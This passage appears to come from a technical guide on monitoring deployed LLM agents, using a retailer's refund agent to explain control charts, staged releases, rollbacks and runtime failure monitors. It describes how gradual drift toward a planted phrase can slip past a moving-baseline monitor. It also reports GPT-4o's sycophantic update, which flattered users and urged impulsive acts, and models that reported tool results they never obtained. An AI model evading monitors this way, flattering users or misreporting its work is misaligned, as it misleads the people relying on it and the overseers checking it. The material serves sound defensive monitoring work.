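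The calculations also assume that faults occur independently. Xie mainly warns that this assumption is unlikely to hold for language models in service, because users adapt to earlier answers, tools feed results back into later requests, and data sources change. One wrong entry in the order database could cause a dozen faults in an afternoon. If the daily count has a standard deviation of 3.5 instead of the binomial 2.77, a line at 17 is only 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and a three-sigma line would be at 19. The retailer can check the assumption by comparing the standard deviation of past daily counts with the binomial figure.

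Bad days may also come in a row, which is worse for a CUSUM because it adds them up. Replaying past quiet periods in their original order, as the retailer did when it chose its indicators, shows how often the alarm goes off in practice. Xie's paper is a commentary with no experiments of its own, and it offers no ready-made threshold for dependent data.

Xie adds that normal behavior may shift, and cites simulations in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026). Five agents exchanged answers to questions, some with answers that changed over time. A chart with a fixed baseline raised repeated alarms simply because the agents were learning. A chart that recalculated its baseline from the previous 200 steps mostly avoided these alarms.

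The moving baseline created a different weakness by adapting to gradual changes. The chart detected one agent's shift from real answers to a planted phrase when it happened over 10 steps, but largely missed it over 800 steps because the limits rose along with the behavior. Meanwhile, the other agents' accuracy settled at a lower level. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off.

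The refund agent could decline in the same way without any sabotage. If its fault rate rose steadily from 4% to 8% over a year, a baseline taken from the previous 30 days would never trail it by more than about a third of a percentage point. The alarm would almost never go off, and by the end of the year the retailer would be losing an extra $4,800 a day. For faulty refunds, the retailer should keep the baseline at 4% until a manager decides to change it, because that is the loss rate the company has agreed to accept. A moving baseline suits signals such as steps per run better, because they can change for harmless reasons.

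### Watching many indicators at once

Each additional alarm adds false alarms. A company with 20 agents, each with 200 grades a day and an alarm line at 17 faults, would get a false alarm about every 17 days. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of alarms. Here it raises each line to 20 faults. The company then gets a false alarm about every nine months, but the average time to detect a doubled fault rate rises from 2.3 days to 5.6.

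Methods that accumulate evidence, such as CUSUM, lose much less. A correction for 20 agents requires 20 times as much evidence for each alarm, but a doubled fault rate multiplies the evidence about 26-fold a day, so the correction adds only about one day to CUSUM's delay. The case for CUSUM is therefore stronger for a large fleet than for a single agent.

Li applied the same correction to 30 separate streams, one for each combination of five quality criteria and six topics, so each stream needed evidence of 300 instead of 10 to raise an alarm. A monitor that pooled the topics never detected a mild decline that affected only one of them, even when a strong judge graded 30% of the traffic. The separate streams detected it with the same amount of grading.

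Requiring two indicators to agree also reduces false alarms. In the retailer's replay, only two of the six declines set off both alarms in time, so requiring both would have missed the other four.

The retailer can also divide the false-alarm budget unequally among the indicators, giving more to the faulty-refund count, where a day's delay costs $4,800, and less to a signal that only prompts someone to look at a trace. Disclosure of a customer's address needs no statistical threshold, because one confirmed case is reason enough to stop the agent.

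## Releasing changes in stages and rolling them back

Declines often begin with a change that the operator made. Google's *Canarying Releases* attributes most of the company's incidents to new software or new configurations. The retailer can't control when a supplier alters its model, but it can control how its own changes reach customers. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Test the new version on stored tasks.
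2. Run it beside the old version on real requests without letting it act.
3. Give it a small share of the requests, which is called a canary release.
4. Compare the two versions over the same period.
5. Widen the release or roll it back.

Suppose the retailer wants to move the refund agent to a newer model.

### Testing on stored tasks

Stored tasks come from past requests and incidents. The agent has to see the data as they were at the time, because an order from March may now show a refund that was paid later. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) handles this by recording every model reply, tool call and routing decision in a run, so that a developer can replay the run with some steps taken from the record and others executed with new code.

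In one of the six incidents, an agent used the order number as the refund amount. The test replays the model's faulty request from the record but runs the refund tool live, so it passes if the tool caps refunds and fails otherwise. If the test also replayed the tool's recorded reply, the cap would not affect the result.

Chawla and Koul then made 192 small changes to the safeguards in the six incidents. Only 82 made a difference on the recorded input. The tests caught 51 of these, and in the other 31 the altered safeguard still blocked the unsafe action. No test built from these recordings could have caught the remaining 110, because each recording covers a single input. All six agents used simulated models, so the results apply to changes in tools and checks, not to a change of model.

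The retailer has to run a new model to test it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying past conversations through a candidate model to see how it would behave once deployed. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends that the operator rerun a fixed set of important tasks and past failures after any change to the model, the prompts, the retrieval ranking or the underlying documents. The outputs may be worded differently as long as they break no rule.

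In a small manual trial, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that one Claude model wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python and another wrapped its output in extra fields. Either could break a payment tool that expects a fixed format. One model also passed every test of a database function but failed one the next day. The paper suggests that an unannounced infrastructure change may have been the cause. Models' answers also vary by chance, so the retailer should run each task several times.

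### Comparing the versions task by task

Suppose both versions attempt the same 1,000 stored refunds. The old version gets 40 wrong and the new one 55. If these were two separate samples, a gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. But the retailer also knows which refunds each version got wrong:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 940 | 20 |
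| Old version wrong | 5 | 35 |

The 975 refunds on which the versions had the same result don't help to decide which is better. The versions differed on the other 25. If they were equally good, each would be wrong on about half of those, and the chance that the new version would be wrong on 20 or more would be 0.2%, the same as the chance of 20 or more heads in 25 coin tosses.

Quinn McNemar published a test based on this idea in 1947. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) use an exact, one-sided version of it to check whether changes that make a model cheaper to run also make it worse. They used six benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total, except for the largest model, which they tested on five benchmarks with 20,282 questions. When they reran the unchanged 8-billion-parameter model or moved it to other hardware or serving software, its results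 changed on 1.3–2.8% of questions, but the test found no decline in any of these cases.

The paper's headline drop of 0.3 percentage points came from running Llama 3.3 70B at lower numerical precision. The lower-precision version was wrong on 453 of the 848 questions that only one version got right, and at least that many would occur by chance 2.5% of the time. The drop is close to the limit of what the test can detect. The test has three variants, and a decline is reported if any of them gives a probability below 5%, so the overall false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%. One variant did not flag this drop, and by the paper's formula, the main variant would catch a true drop of this size only about 64% of the time.

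The same formula gives the smallest drop that the main variant detects 80% of the time with a 5% chance of a false alarm:

smallest detectable drop ≈ 2.49 × √(f / N)

Here N is the number of tasks and f is the share on which the versions' results differ. With 1,000 tasks and f = 5%, the smallest detectable drop is 1.8 points. Agents may be much less consistent than this. If an agent had a 75% chance of success on every task, two runs of the same version would differ on 37.5% of tasks, and the smallest detectable drop would be 4.8 points. The retailer can reduce this noise by running each task several times and comparing the averages. Kübler and colleagues provide a related test for this.

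They also suggest removing tasks whose result rarely changes. They ran a model ten times on 12,032 questions with some randomness added, and 5,604 questions had the same result every time. The remaining questions still contained 86–89% of the differences that two lower-precision versions produced. This works for small changes to one model. When switching to another model, the retailer should keep the easy tasks, since the new model may fail some that the old one always got right.

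Comparing each version only with the previous one can miss a gradual change, just as a moving baseline can. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors more often with each generation, while no evaluation score dropped sharply. The retailer should therefore also compare each new version with a fixed older one.

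### Running beside the old version

Next, the retailer copies real requests to the new version while the old one keeps serving customers. Google calls this traffic teeing and warns that the copied requests can interfere with live service if the two versions share stored data. During this test, the new version of the refund agent must not pay anyone, email customers or alter orders, so its payment tool should record the intended payment and return a success message.

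This stage gives paired results on current requests, and staff need to grade only the requests on which the versions decide differently. If that is 5% of the day's 2,000 requests, they grade 100, which takes five hours. By the formula above, one day of this grading can detect a rise of 1.2 points in the fault rate, compared with 3.9 points from the usual random sample of 200. The comparison is less reliable in long conversations. If the new version asks for a photo of the damage and the old one asks for the delivery date, the customer's reply will answer only the old version's question.

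### Releasing to a small share

A canary release lets the new version act on some live requests. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests giving a new prompt 5–10% of traffic for 24–48 hours. At 5%, the refund agent's new version would handle 200 requests in two days. Even if staff graded them all, a limit of 15 faults would catch a doubled fault rate only 64% of the time. With 500 graded requests after five days, a limit of 31 faults would catch a doubling 94% of the time, with about a 1% chance of rejecting a sound version.

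The retailer has time to wait. At a 5% share, a doubled fault rate costs an extra $240 a day, so the $15,000 allowance would last two months. If the new version got every refund wrong, the allowance would last about two and a half days, compared with three hours at full release.

Google advises against comparing the new version's results with those from before its release, because time is one of the largest sources of change. If a sale begins on the release date, the new version may look worse only because its requests are harder. The retailer should compare both versions over the same five days. With 1,000 graded refunds from the old version, this comparison catches a doubling about 86% of the time. The fixed limit catches it more often, because chance affects both groups in the comparison, but a sale won't distort the comparison.

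The two versions also need separate figures. In Google's example, a new version that fails 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic adds one percentage point to the overall error rate. Google also recommends running one canary at a time and notes that one version's reply can influence a request that the other handles. A customer refused by the new version might try again and reach the old one, so the retailer should assign each customer to one version.

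If the first five days go well, the retailer could raise the share to 10% and wait 14 days for the first true losses. An undetected doubling would cost at most another $6,720 in that time.

### What a rollback has to restore

Restoring last week's model won't restore last week's behavior if something else has changed too. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) lists changes to the prompt, the knowledge base, the tools and the model as reasons to retest an agent. A release record for the refund agent should include these and a few more:

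- the exact model version and its settings, such as how long it reasons
- the instructions
- the tools and the descriptions of them that the model reads
- the documents the agent can look up and the method that ranks them
- the surrounding software, including feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on or off) and the rules for shortening old conversations
- the serving software and hardware, if the retailer runs the model itself
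- the judge model, its instructions and the baseline of each indicator

The retailer should restore the whole set unless there is a reason not to. If the terms of sale changed last week, for example, restoring the old documents would make the agent apply expired terms.

A rollback may not be able to restore everything. A supplier may have withdrawn the old model, or the new version may have saved notes in the agent's memory that mislead the old one. The retailer should rehearse a rollback before the release to find these problems.

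A team can make rollbacks fast by keeping both versions installed and changing only where requests go. Google calls this blue/green deployment and notes that it takes twice the resources. A retailer that pays a supplier for each model call can usually keep an old version ready for much less.

### Error budgets and burn-rate alerts

Software teams often use an error budget to decide how urgently to respond to failures. If the target is for 99.9% of requests to succeed over 30 days, the budget is the 0.1% that may fail. The burn rate is the current error rate divided by the allowed rate, so at a burn rate of 1 the budget lasts exactly 30 days.

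Google's *Alerting on SLOs* (SLO stands for service level objective, the target) recommends the alerts below. An alert goes off only if the burn rate exceeds the multiple over both windows. The shorter window makes the alert stop soon after the problem does. A page interrupts someone at once, while a ticket can wait until the next working day. The last column assumes that the retailer allows 5% of refunds to be faulty:

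| Response | Windows | Burn rate | Faulty refunds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page | 1 hour and 5 minutes | 14.4 | 72% |
| Page | 6 hours and 30 minutes | 6 | 30% |
| Ticket | 24 hours and 2 hours | 3 | 15% |
| Ticket | 3 days and 6 hours | 1 | 5% |

A rise to 8% gives a burn rate of only 1.6, so neither page would go off. If the allowance were above 6.9%, the first page would not go off even if every refund were faulty. Google points out the same problem for a service with a 90% target.

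The slowest ticket would detect the decline after about 18 hours if the retailer knew immediately which refunds were faulty. But three days of grading cover only 600 refunds, and on about 9% of normal days more than the permitted 30 of them would be faulty, triggering a false ticket. A control chart therefore suits the fault rate better.

Burn-rate alerts are better for failures that software can recognize immediately. If 0.1% of calls to the payment system are allowed to fail, the first alert goes off when 1.44% fail, which would reveal an outage within minutes.

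The budget can also guide releases. The 5% allowance permits 3,000 faulty refunds over 30 days, and normal service produces 2,400. If a release doubled the fault rate, it would use up the remaining 600 in seven and a half days across the whole fleet, or in 150 days in a canary covering 5% of the fleet.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update, April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had gone through evaluations on stored tasks, hands-on trials by experts, safety checks and an A/B test with a small number of users.

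Results on the stored tasks generally looked good, and users in the live comparison seemed to like the new model. The only warning came from some expert testers, who thought its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no release test measured it. The company decided that the positive user data outweighed the testers' impressions.

A larger canary probably wouldn't have revealed the problem either. The live comparison used measures such as thumbs-up ratings, and OpenAI had added the same kind of ratings to the update's training rewards. People tend to rate agreeable replies highly, so the ratings could improve as the model got worse. The retailer would make a similar mistake if it judged a new refund agent by customer satisfaction, because an agent that approved every request would score very well.

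OpenAI watched usage and feedback for two days after the release and concluded by Sunday, April 27, that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night to limit the harm. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours, so some users had the update for around five days. OpenAI then added sycophancy to its release tests and committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the user data look good.

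### Anthropic's serving bugs, August 2025

The decline in Claude's replies in August 2025 lasted much longer. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces it to three bugs in the systems that serve the model:

| Bug | Introduced | Effect | Fix or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | August 5 | Worse replies to 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, and to 16% in the worst hour | From September 4 |
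| Servers had a wrong setting | August 25 | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, and errors in code | September 2 |
| New code exposed a compiler bug | August 25–26 | The model sometimes lost its most probable next token | September 4 and 12 |

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from normal variation and did not open an investigation until late in the month. Its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its spot checks and canary groups also did not prevent the bugs from reaching users. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine.

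The first bug was initially too rare for most tests to detect. If a similar bug ruined 0.8% of the refund agent's work, the fault rate would rise from 4% to about 4.8%. The retailer would need about 3,900 grades, or nearly three weeks of grading, to detect the rise reliably, according to the single-sample formula in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*.

On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong type of server. Complaints surged the same day, but the company did not immediately connect them with the change, which seemed unrelated to quality. Users' experiences differed widely because the system tended to send a user's follow-up requests to the same server. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server, while others noticed nothing.

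The third bug shows why a release record should include old workarounds. Anthropic had added one in December 2024 for a related fault and removed it in August because a rewrite seemed to have fixed the cause. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug.

Anthropic's public incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the problem as resolved on September 17, six weeks after the first bug appeared. The company developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones and added a release test for unexpected characters. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. A pre-release test could not have caught the surge of August 29, which came from a later change to the servers.

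### Claude Code and Codex

The 2026 decline in Claude Code followed a similar pattern. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the agent's default reasoning effort to make it faster, accepting a slight loss of intelligence that its tests had shown. It reversed the change 34 days later, after users objected. The bug that discarded earlier reasoning lasted 15 days. It got through code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests, and it affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One of them hid the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version.

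Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's instructions, and to test the effect of individual lines. More of its staff will use the same version as customers. For changes that might make the agent less intelligent, it will use a gradual rollout and a waiting period, a safeguard it adopted only after the decline.

Complaints don't always lead to a single cause. In fall 2025, users reported that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had got worse, but the main product metrics showed nothing unusual. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team removed more than 60 feature flags to narrow the search, moved all OpenAI staff to the same setup as customers, and tested each type of hardware. The team found slightly worse results on some older machines, poorer work after the agent had summarized a long conversation several times,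 and a bug that made replies switch languages in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. None of these explained a steady decline. The most useful addition was a feedback command that linked each complaint to the conversation and hardware behind it, so engineers could investigate individual reports even when the averages looked normal.

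## Stopping a single run before it fails

After a release passes every stage, the refund agent still gets 4% of requests wrong, or 80 faulty refunds a day. The control charts only detect a rise in that rate. Stopping individual runs can prevent some of these refunds if the stop comes before the payment.

### Limits on steps, time, spending and repeats

A stuck agent can repeat itself until something outside it ends the run. In a live test in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, looping agents ran for 30 steps. When Dubey added a circuit breaker, it ended all five test runs after 10 steps. Long runs are expensive because the model usually rereads the whole conversation at every step. If each step adds the same amount of text, the model reads about 8.5 times as much in a 30-step run as in a 10-step run.

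The retailer can set its limits from its own successful runs. Suppose it takes 299 refunds that graders judged correct and finds these invented values:

| Quantity | Typical sound run | Highest of 299 sound runs |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 6 | 14 |
| Time | 40 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Model cost | $0.05 | $0.31 |
| Identical calls with identical results | 1 | 3 |

The software that runs the agent then ends any run that exceeds any value in the last column. The sample size is 299 because, if more than 1% of sound runs exceeded a certain value, the chance that none of 299 did so would be less than 0.99²⁹⁹, or 5%. The retailer can therefore be 95% confident that each limit will stop at most 1% of sound runs, which is 19 a day. The usual number will be closer to six, because on average one new sound run in 300 exceeds the highest of 299. To lower that maximum to 0.1% with the same confidence, the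 retailer would need 2,995 sound runs, or about 16 days of grading. Failed runs don't belong in the sample, since they are often longer and would raise the limits.

An agent may have a good reason to repeat a call, such as to check whether the courier has updated its record, so the repeat limit counts only calls that return the same result. The time limit should take effect between steps, because cutting off a payment halfway would leave the retailer unsure whether the money had gone out.

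Limits stop runs that go on too long, but many bad runs are short. A refund agent that skips the order lookup takes fewer steps than usual and costs less. A limit on errors can also miss bad runs, because a wrong tool call may not produce an error. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, replaced one argument of an agent's first tool call with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester instead of London. Where the altered call ran without errors, the share of wrong final answers rose from 26.3% to 71.0%, and the agents rarely repeated the call with the right value. A rule that ended a run at its second tool error did not help, since it stopped 3.2% of runs with the planted mistake and 3.5% of runs on the same tasks without it.

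### Turning a verifier's scores into a stopping rule

To catch short failures, a monitor has to judge what the agent is doing. A verifier is a model that scores a run after each step, often by estimating its chance of success. Stopping the run when that estimate falls below, say, 5% doesn't limit false alarms to 5%, even if the estimates are perfectly accurate.

*E-valuator*, a methods paper from researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech and several universities, gives an example. Suppose a verifier gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1% a 50% chance, and both estimates are correct. A rule that stops every run with a chance of 1% or less will stop about half of the runs that would have succeeded, because about half of the successes come from the group with a 0.5% chance. Checking after every step makes this worse, because each run that would have succeeded then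 has several chances to trigger the rule.

*E-valuator* replaces the obvious rule with a procedure that works for any verifier:

1. The operator collects finished runs with known outcomes, has the verifier score every step, and splits the runs randomly into two halves.
2. On the first half, a simple classifier learns to estimate the chance of success from all the scores up to a given step.
3. The method converts this estimate into a density ratio, which measures how much more common such scores are in failed runs than in successful ones.
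4. In the second half, it looks only at the successful runs and records the highest ratio that each one reached at any step.
5. It sets the threshold from these highest values and stops a live run the first time its ratio goes above the threshold.

The density ratio after step t is:

Mₜ = p₀(S₁, …, Sₜ) / p₁(S₁, …, Sₜ) ≈ ((1 − g) / g) × (π / (1 − π))

Here S₁ to Sₜ are the scores so far, p₀ and p₁ are their probability densities in failed and successful runs, g is the classifier's estimated chance of success, and π is the share of all runs that succeed. For the refund agent, π is 0.96. If g is 0.8 after the third step, the ratio is (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.96 / 0.04) = 6, which means such scores are six times as likely in a failed run as in a successful one.

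The ratio is useful because, if the two densities were known exactly, it would on average accumulate evidence against a failing run at least as fast as any other measure of this kind. Using each successful run's highest value solves the problem of repeated checks, because if that value doesn't exceed the threshold, no check during the run will.

The guarantee has two parts. The operator chooses α, the largest acceptable share of successful runs to stop, and δ, the acceptable risk that an unlucky calibration sample will break that limit. The threshold exists only if the second half contains enough successful runs:

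n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

With both at 5%, n must be at least 58.4, so the operator needs 59 successful runs, and the threshold is the highest of their values. The same calculation gave 299 runs for the step limit. With fewer than 59 runs, the method sets the threshold to infinity and never stops a run. With many more, it can use a lower threshold and catch more failures. If the highest value were 9, the retailer would stop any refund run whose estimated chance of success fell below 73%.

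Because of the split, the operator needs about 118 successful runs in all. The retailer could collect that many from the refund agent in less than a day of grading, but it would also collect only about five faulty runs, leaving two or three to train the classifier. The paper found that a few hundred runs were enough and that 100 gave noisier results, but it tested this on math problems that the agent got wrong 43% of the time. The retailer would have to grade for about 13 days to give its classifier 50 faulty runs. The guarantee also assumes that future successful runs resemble the calibration runs, so the retailer would have to recalibrate after changing the model or the instructions.

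The researchers tested the method with three agents on six sets of questions, three of them math. It kept false alarms within the chosen limit on all six. A variant of the e-value threshold, 1/α, exceeded the limit on four, probably because the density ratio is only an estimate.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, *E-valuator* caught 78% of failing runs and stopped 31% of successful ones, with the limit on stopping successful runs set at 40%. Raw verifier scores caught 84% of failing runs but stopped 60% of successful ones. Few operators would accept stopping successful runs at either rate. The verifiers were weak, with AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.70, and a better verifier would catch more failures at the same limit.

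Stopping runs early also looks only modestly better than skipping problems at random. On one set of math problems, stopping early used 84% of the original tokens and kept 86% of the correct answers. Skipping 16% of the problems at random would use about the same share of tokens and keep about 84% of the correct answers. The best result was 90% of the correct answers for 80% of the tokens.

### Forecasting failure from the steps so far

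*E-valuator* requires a separately built verifier. Other researchers have built monitors that learn to recognize failing runs directly. These monitors differ in what they learn from.

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu et al., 2026) trains a monitor on stored runs labelled only with their final outcome. Software converts each step into a record of the action, the tool, its arguments and the result. A small neural network processes these records in order and updates the estimated chance that the run will fail within a chosen number of further steps. The monitor doesn't call a language model while monitoring. The alarm threshold is again based on the highest risk estimated during each successful run, this time with a target false-alarm rate of 10%.

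The study used about 62,000 runs from four benchmarks. Averaged over the different forecast lengths, the monitor caught between 56% and 93% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service, is the closest of the four to the refund agent. On that benchmark, a monitor that forecast failure within three steps caught 99.7% of failed runs and raised false alarms in 12.3% of successful ones. On average, its warning came with about a sixth of the run remaining. A monitor that forecast failure at any later point gave its warning with over half the run remaining, but caught only 87.8% of failed runs.

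In a 15-step run, the shorter warning comes with two or three steps left, when the refund agent may already have paid. Every version the researchers trained also exceeded the 10% false-alarm target on τ²-Bench. Their threshold limits the false-alarm rate only on average over calibration samples, while *E-valuator* adds a margin in case the calibration sample is unrepresentative.

Huang and colleagues also turn the monitor into a diagram, averaging 5 to 32 states, that shows a person where a failing run left the usual path. They used one diagram to check five retail rules, including which orders an agent may cancel and where it may send a refund. Of 265 runs the benchmark counted as successful, 21 broke at least one rule. A monitor trained on outcomes learns to treat runs like these as acceptable. The retailer should therefore train the monitor on grades that cover both how the agent reached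 its decision and whether the amount was right.

*AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to find the step at which a run goes wrong. The paper defines this decisive error as the earliest step whose correction could still have led to success. The model, which is fairly small at 7 billion parameters, reads the run after every step and either lets it continue or raises an alarm that names the step and the agent responsible.

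The training data contain about 2,300 runs on math, coding and general tasks. For failures that occurred naturally, a panel of language models voted on where the error was. The researchers created other failures by inserting a mistake into a successful run and letting the system continue. The auditor first trained on pairs of partial runs that differed only in whether they included the decisive error. It then received rewards for naming the agent that made the error and a step close to where it occurred.

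The auditor identified the exact step in 59.5% of failed runs and raised false alarms in 2.4% of successful ones. The best general-purpose model in the comparison, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, identified the step in 54.0% of failed runs but raised false alarms in 43.2% of successful ones. The auditor's accuracy was about the same, at 57.7%, on an outside benchmark with different software. Its false-alarm rate would probably be higher in live service, because Zhang and colleagues removed every successful run that contained an invalid tool call. Real agents often make such a call, read the error message and recover.

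Unlike the previous two monitors, *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) needs a definition of what could go wrong. An expert lists yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen, and marks the dangerous combinations. The software counts how often past runs moved from each combination, or state, to every other. For example, the robot turned the stove on in 31 of its 184 moves from one starting state. The monitor uses these frequencies to calculate the chance that the run will stay safe from its present state, and intervenes when that chance falls below a threshold.

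The method was tested in a driving simulator whose autopilot was not a language model. At a setting with no false alarms, the average warning time before a violation was up to 15.8 seconds, depending on the scenario, but only a third of a second in one collision scenario. The model for each scenario was built from just 30 recorded drives, well below the number required for the method's accuracy guarantee.

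Forecasting suits dangers that build up, such as an unattended stove. It adds little when the danger is a single action that software can refuse. For example, the payment system can reject any payment made without an order lookup, so the retailer doesn't need to estimate the chance that a run will end in one.

### Learning what healthy runs look like

Dubey's monitor in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* learns only from healthy runs, so it needs no examples of failure, which may be scarce for a new agent. It predicts what the next step should look like from the text, the model's uncertainty, and details such as the tool used and the time taken. For each kind of signal, it keeps a cumulative sum (CUSUM) of deviations from its predictions, and it raises an alarm when any sum gets too high. Scoring a step takes about 0.2 milliseconds.

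The monitor's success depended on the kind of failure. Across nine collections of real runs, it caught 48–100% of loops and 17–100% of cascading tool errors. Five collections contained runs in which the agent abandoned its goal, and in four of them the monitor caught at least 66% of those runs. It caught at most 20% of runs in which a search returned the wrong document, because the agent carried on as usual. Adding measurements of the tools' results raised detection of corrupted content from 27% to 58% without worsening detection of changes in behavior.

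Dubey planted most of these failures, and the monitor did much worse on natural ones. In 30 runs without planted faults, it caught one of three invented figures. Even after Dubey recalibrated it on similar runs, it flagged 36% of the healthy runs.

When the monitor was moved to a different model without recalibration, its AUROC fell to about chance, as in the earlier comparison of baselines, and it flagged 75% of healthy runs. At that rate, the refund agent's monitor would hold up 1,440 sound refunds a day, so the retailer should switch off automatic stops when it changes models and turn them back on only after recalibrating the monitor.

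A monitor may also have too little time to act. Dubey tested this monitor on Zhang and colleagues' data, where 61% of failed runs ended within three steps of the error. With false alarms limited to 5%, it caught only 4.8% of the failures. Its scores still ranked failed runs above sound ones fairly well (an AUROC of 0.745), so they might help staff decide which finished runs to review.

Simple checks did better than the monitor at most of this. The two that recalculate a total and confirm the required tool calls had already caught 93–96% of failures without a false alarm. Dubey then applied them unchanged to a second model family, where they caught all 110 failures and flagged none of the ten sound runs. A third check tests whether a tool's reply has a form that the tool can return. It flagged 46% of runs with corrupted content, nearly always within one step of the corruption. It flagged none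 of 1,825 healthy runs, so its true false-alarm rate is unlikely to exceed 0.16%, or about three sound refunds a day. A fourth tests only whether the run ended with an answer, and it caught all seven runs that had stopped silently.

These checks work because they compare the run with something outside the model's own account, but someone has to know the task well enough to write them. For the refund agent, a check should compare the order number in the lookup with the one in the customer's request, which would catch the kind of mistake Gurram planted. Gurram suggests a check of this kind but regards it as unproven, because it separated good runs from bad ones partly as a result of how the test was designed.

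Sometimes the fault is in the surrounding software and can be fixed without a monitor. In Gurram's tests, some models reported a tool's result without running the tool, in up to 42.5% of runs. In nearly all the commercial models' runs where no tool was run, the model wrote the call and a final answer in a single reply, and the software accepted the answer without running the call. Rejecting any answer that follows an unexecuted call would prevent most of these failures.

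### Going back and trying again

Once a check has failed, the agent can return to an earlier step and try again. Dubey took 55 runs with wrong answers, sent each back to the last step at which it had gathered facts, and reran it with different instructions:

| What the agent received | Wrong runs that recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16% |
| The name of the failed check | 45% |
| An instruction to check its work | 36% |
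| The finding, with the numbers involved | 36% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |
| An approach that adapted to the case | 21% |

The first row is the control, where 16% of the runs recovered by luck. Telling the agent which check had failed recovered 45%, the only clear improvement after correcting for testing five approaches against the same control. Giving the agent the numbers did no better, even though they included the right answer in 26 of the 55 cases. Naming the check took about 6.4 extra model calls for each recovered run.

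Telling the agent which check it had failed accounts for the overall rise in success from 52% to 73%. It broke no correct runs, because the first checks had flagged none of them and so none was rerun. The experiment therefore can't show how often an agent would abandon a right answer after being told it had failed a check.

Retrying helps less when the tool is at fault, because the agent gets the same bad data again. In 25 live runs with five kinds of planted fault, a retry fixed four of the five runs in which the agent had lost sight of its goal and none of the other 20. When a tool was broken or the agent was looping, intervening helped by ending the run sooner.

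### How many sound runs a monitor stops

On a normal day, a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate stops 96 of the refund agent's 1,920 sound runs, more than the day's 80 faults. After the fault rate doubles, there are 80 more faults a day, and the monitor still stops 92 sound runs. Even if it caught every faulty run, it would stop more sound runs than additional faulty ones.

If the monitor catches 80% of the faults, it stops 64 faulty runs and 96 sound ones on a normal day, so 40% of its stops are correct. In a study with 1,000 failures and 1,000 successes, the same monitor would stop 800 faulty runs and 50 sound ones, and 94% of its stops would be correct. Most research on these monitors uses tasks that agents often fail. For the refund agent, the 12.3% false-alarm rate from *PrefixGuard* would mean stopping 236 sound runs a day, and the 2.4% rate from *AgentForesight* would mean stopping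 46.

Whether 96 wrong stops a day are acceptable depends on what happens after a run is stopped. If the agent refuses the refund, 96 customers don't get money they are owed, but if a person reviews the case, those customers only wait a little longer. At three minutes each, reviewing all 160 stopped runs takes eight hours and prevents up to $3,840 in losses, or $24 per run reviewed, which is probably worth the cost. If the monitor caught only 20% of the faults, staff would review 112 runs to prevent $960 in losses, or about $8.60 per run, and the reviews would be much harder to justify.

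If the agent reruns the flagged cases, the benefit depends on four rates:

change in correct runs = faulty runs × catch rate × recovery rate − sound runs × false-alarm rate × spoil rate

The spoil rate is the share of flagged sound runs that the retry turns into failures. With Dubey's recovery rate of 45%, retrying the 64 faulty runs fixes about 29, so retrying does more harm than good if the spoil rate among the 96 sound runs exceeds 30%. A plain retry recovers only 16%, which lowers the break-even spoil rate to about 11%. If the monitor also caught just 20% of the faults, the break-even rate would fall below 3%. Retrying would then reduce the number of correct refunds, because a fresh attempt by the refund agent is wrong about 4% of the time.

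### When intervening does not help

A monitor can therefore predict failures fairly well and still leave the operator worse off. Several of these studies measured how much intervening reduced task completion. In *E-valuator*'s math test, stopping runs early lowered the share of problems solved from 57% to 49%. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested two responses on household agents in a simulator. Adding a warning to the agent's instructions reduced unsafe behavior by 65%, but the agent completed only about 80% as many tasks. Halting the agent reduced unsafe behavior by 94% but left even fewer tasks completed. Losing those tasks may be acceptable when the agent could otherwise start a fire, but it would not be for most refunds.

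A useless monitor can also look effective if an operator counts only wrong answers. Any monitor that stops runs will reduce that count, because a stopped run produces no answer. Gurram therefore compared a monitor that followed fixed rules with one that stopped the same number of runs at random. The rule-based monitor stopped a run at the second tool error, or if the final answer contained a number that appeared in none of the tools' results.

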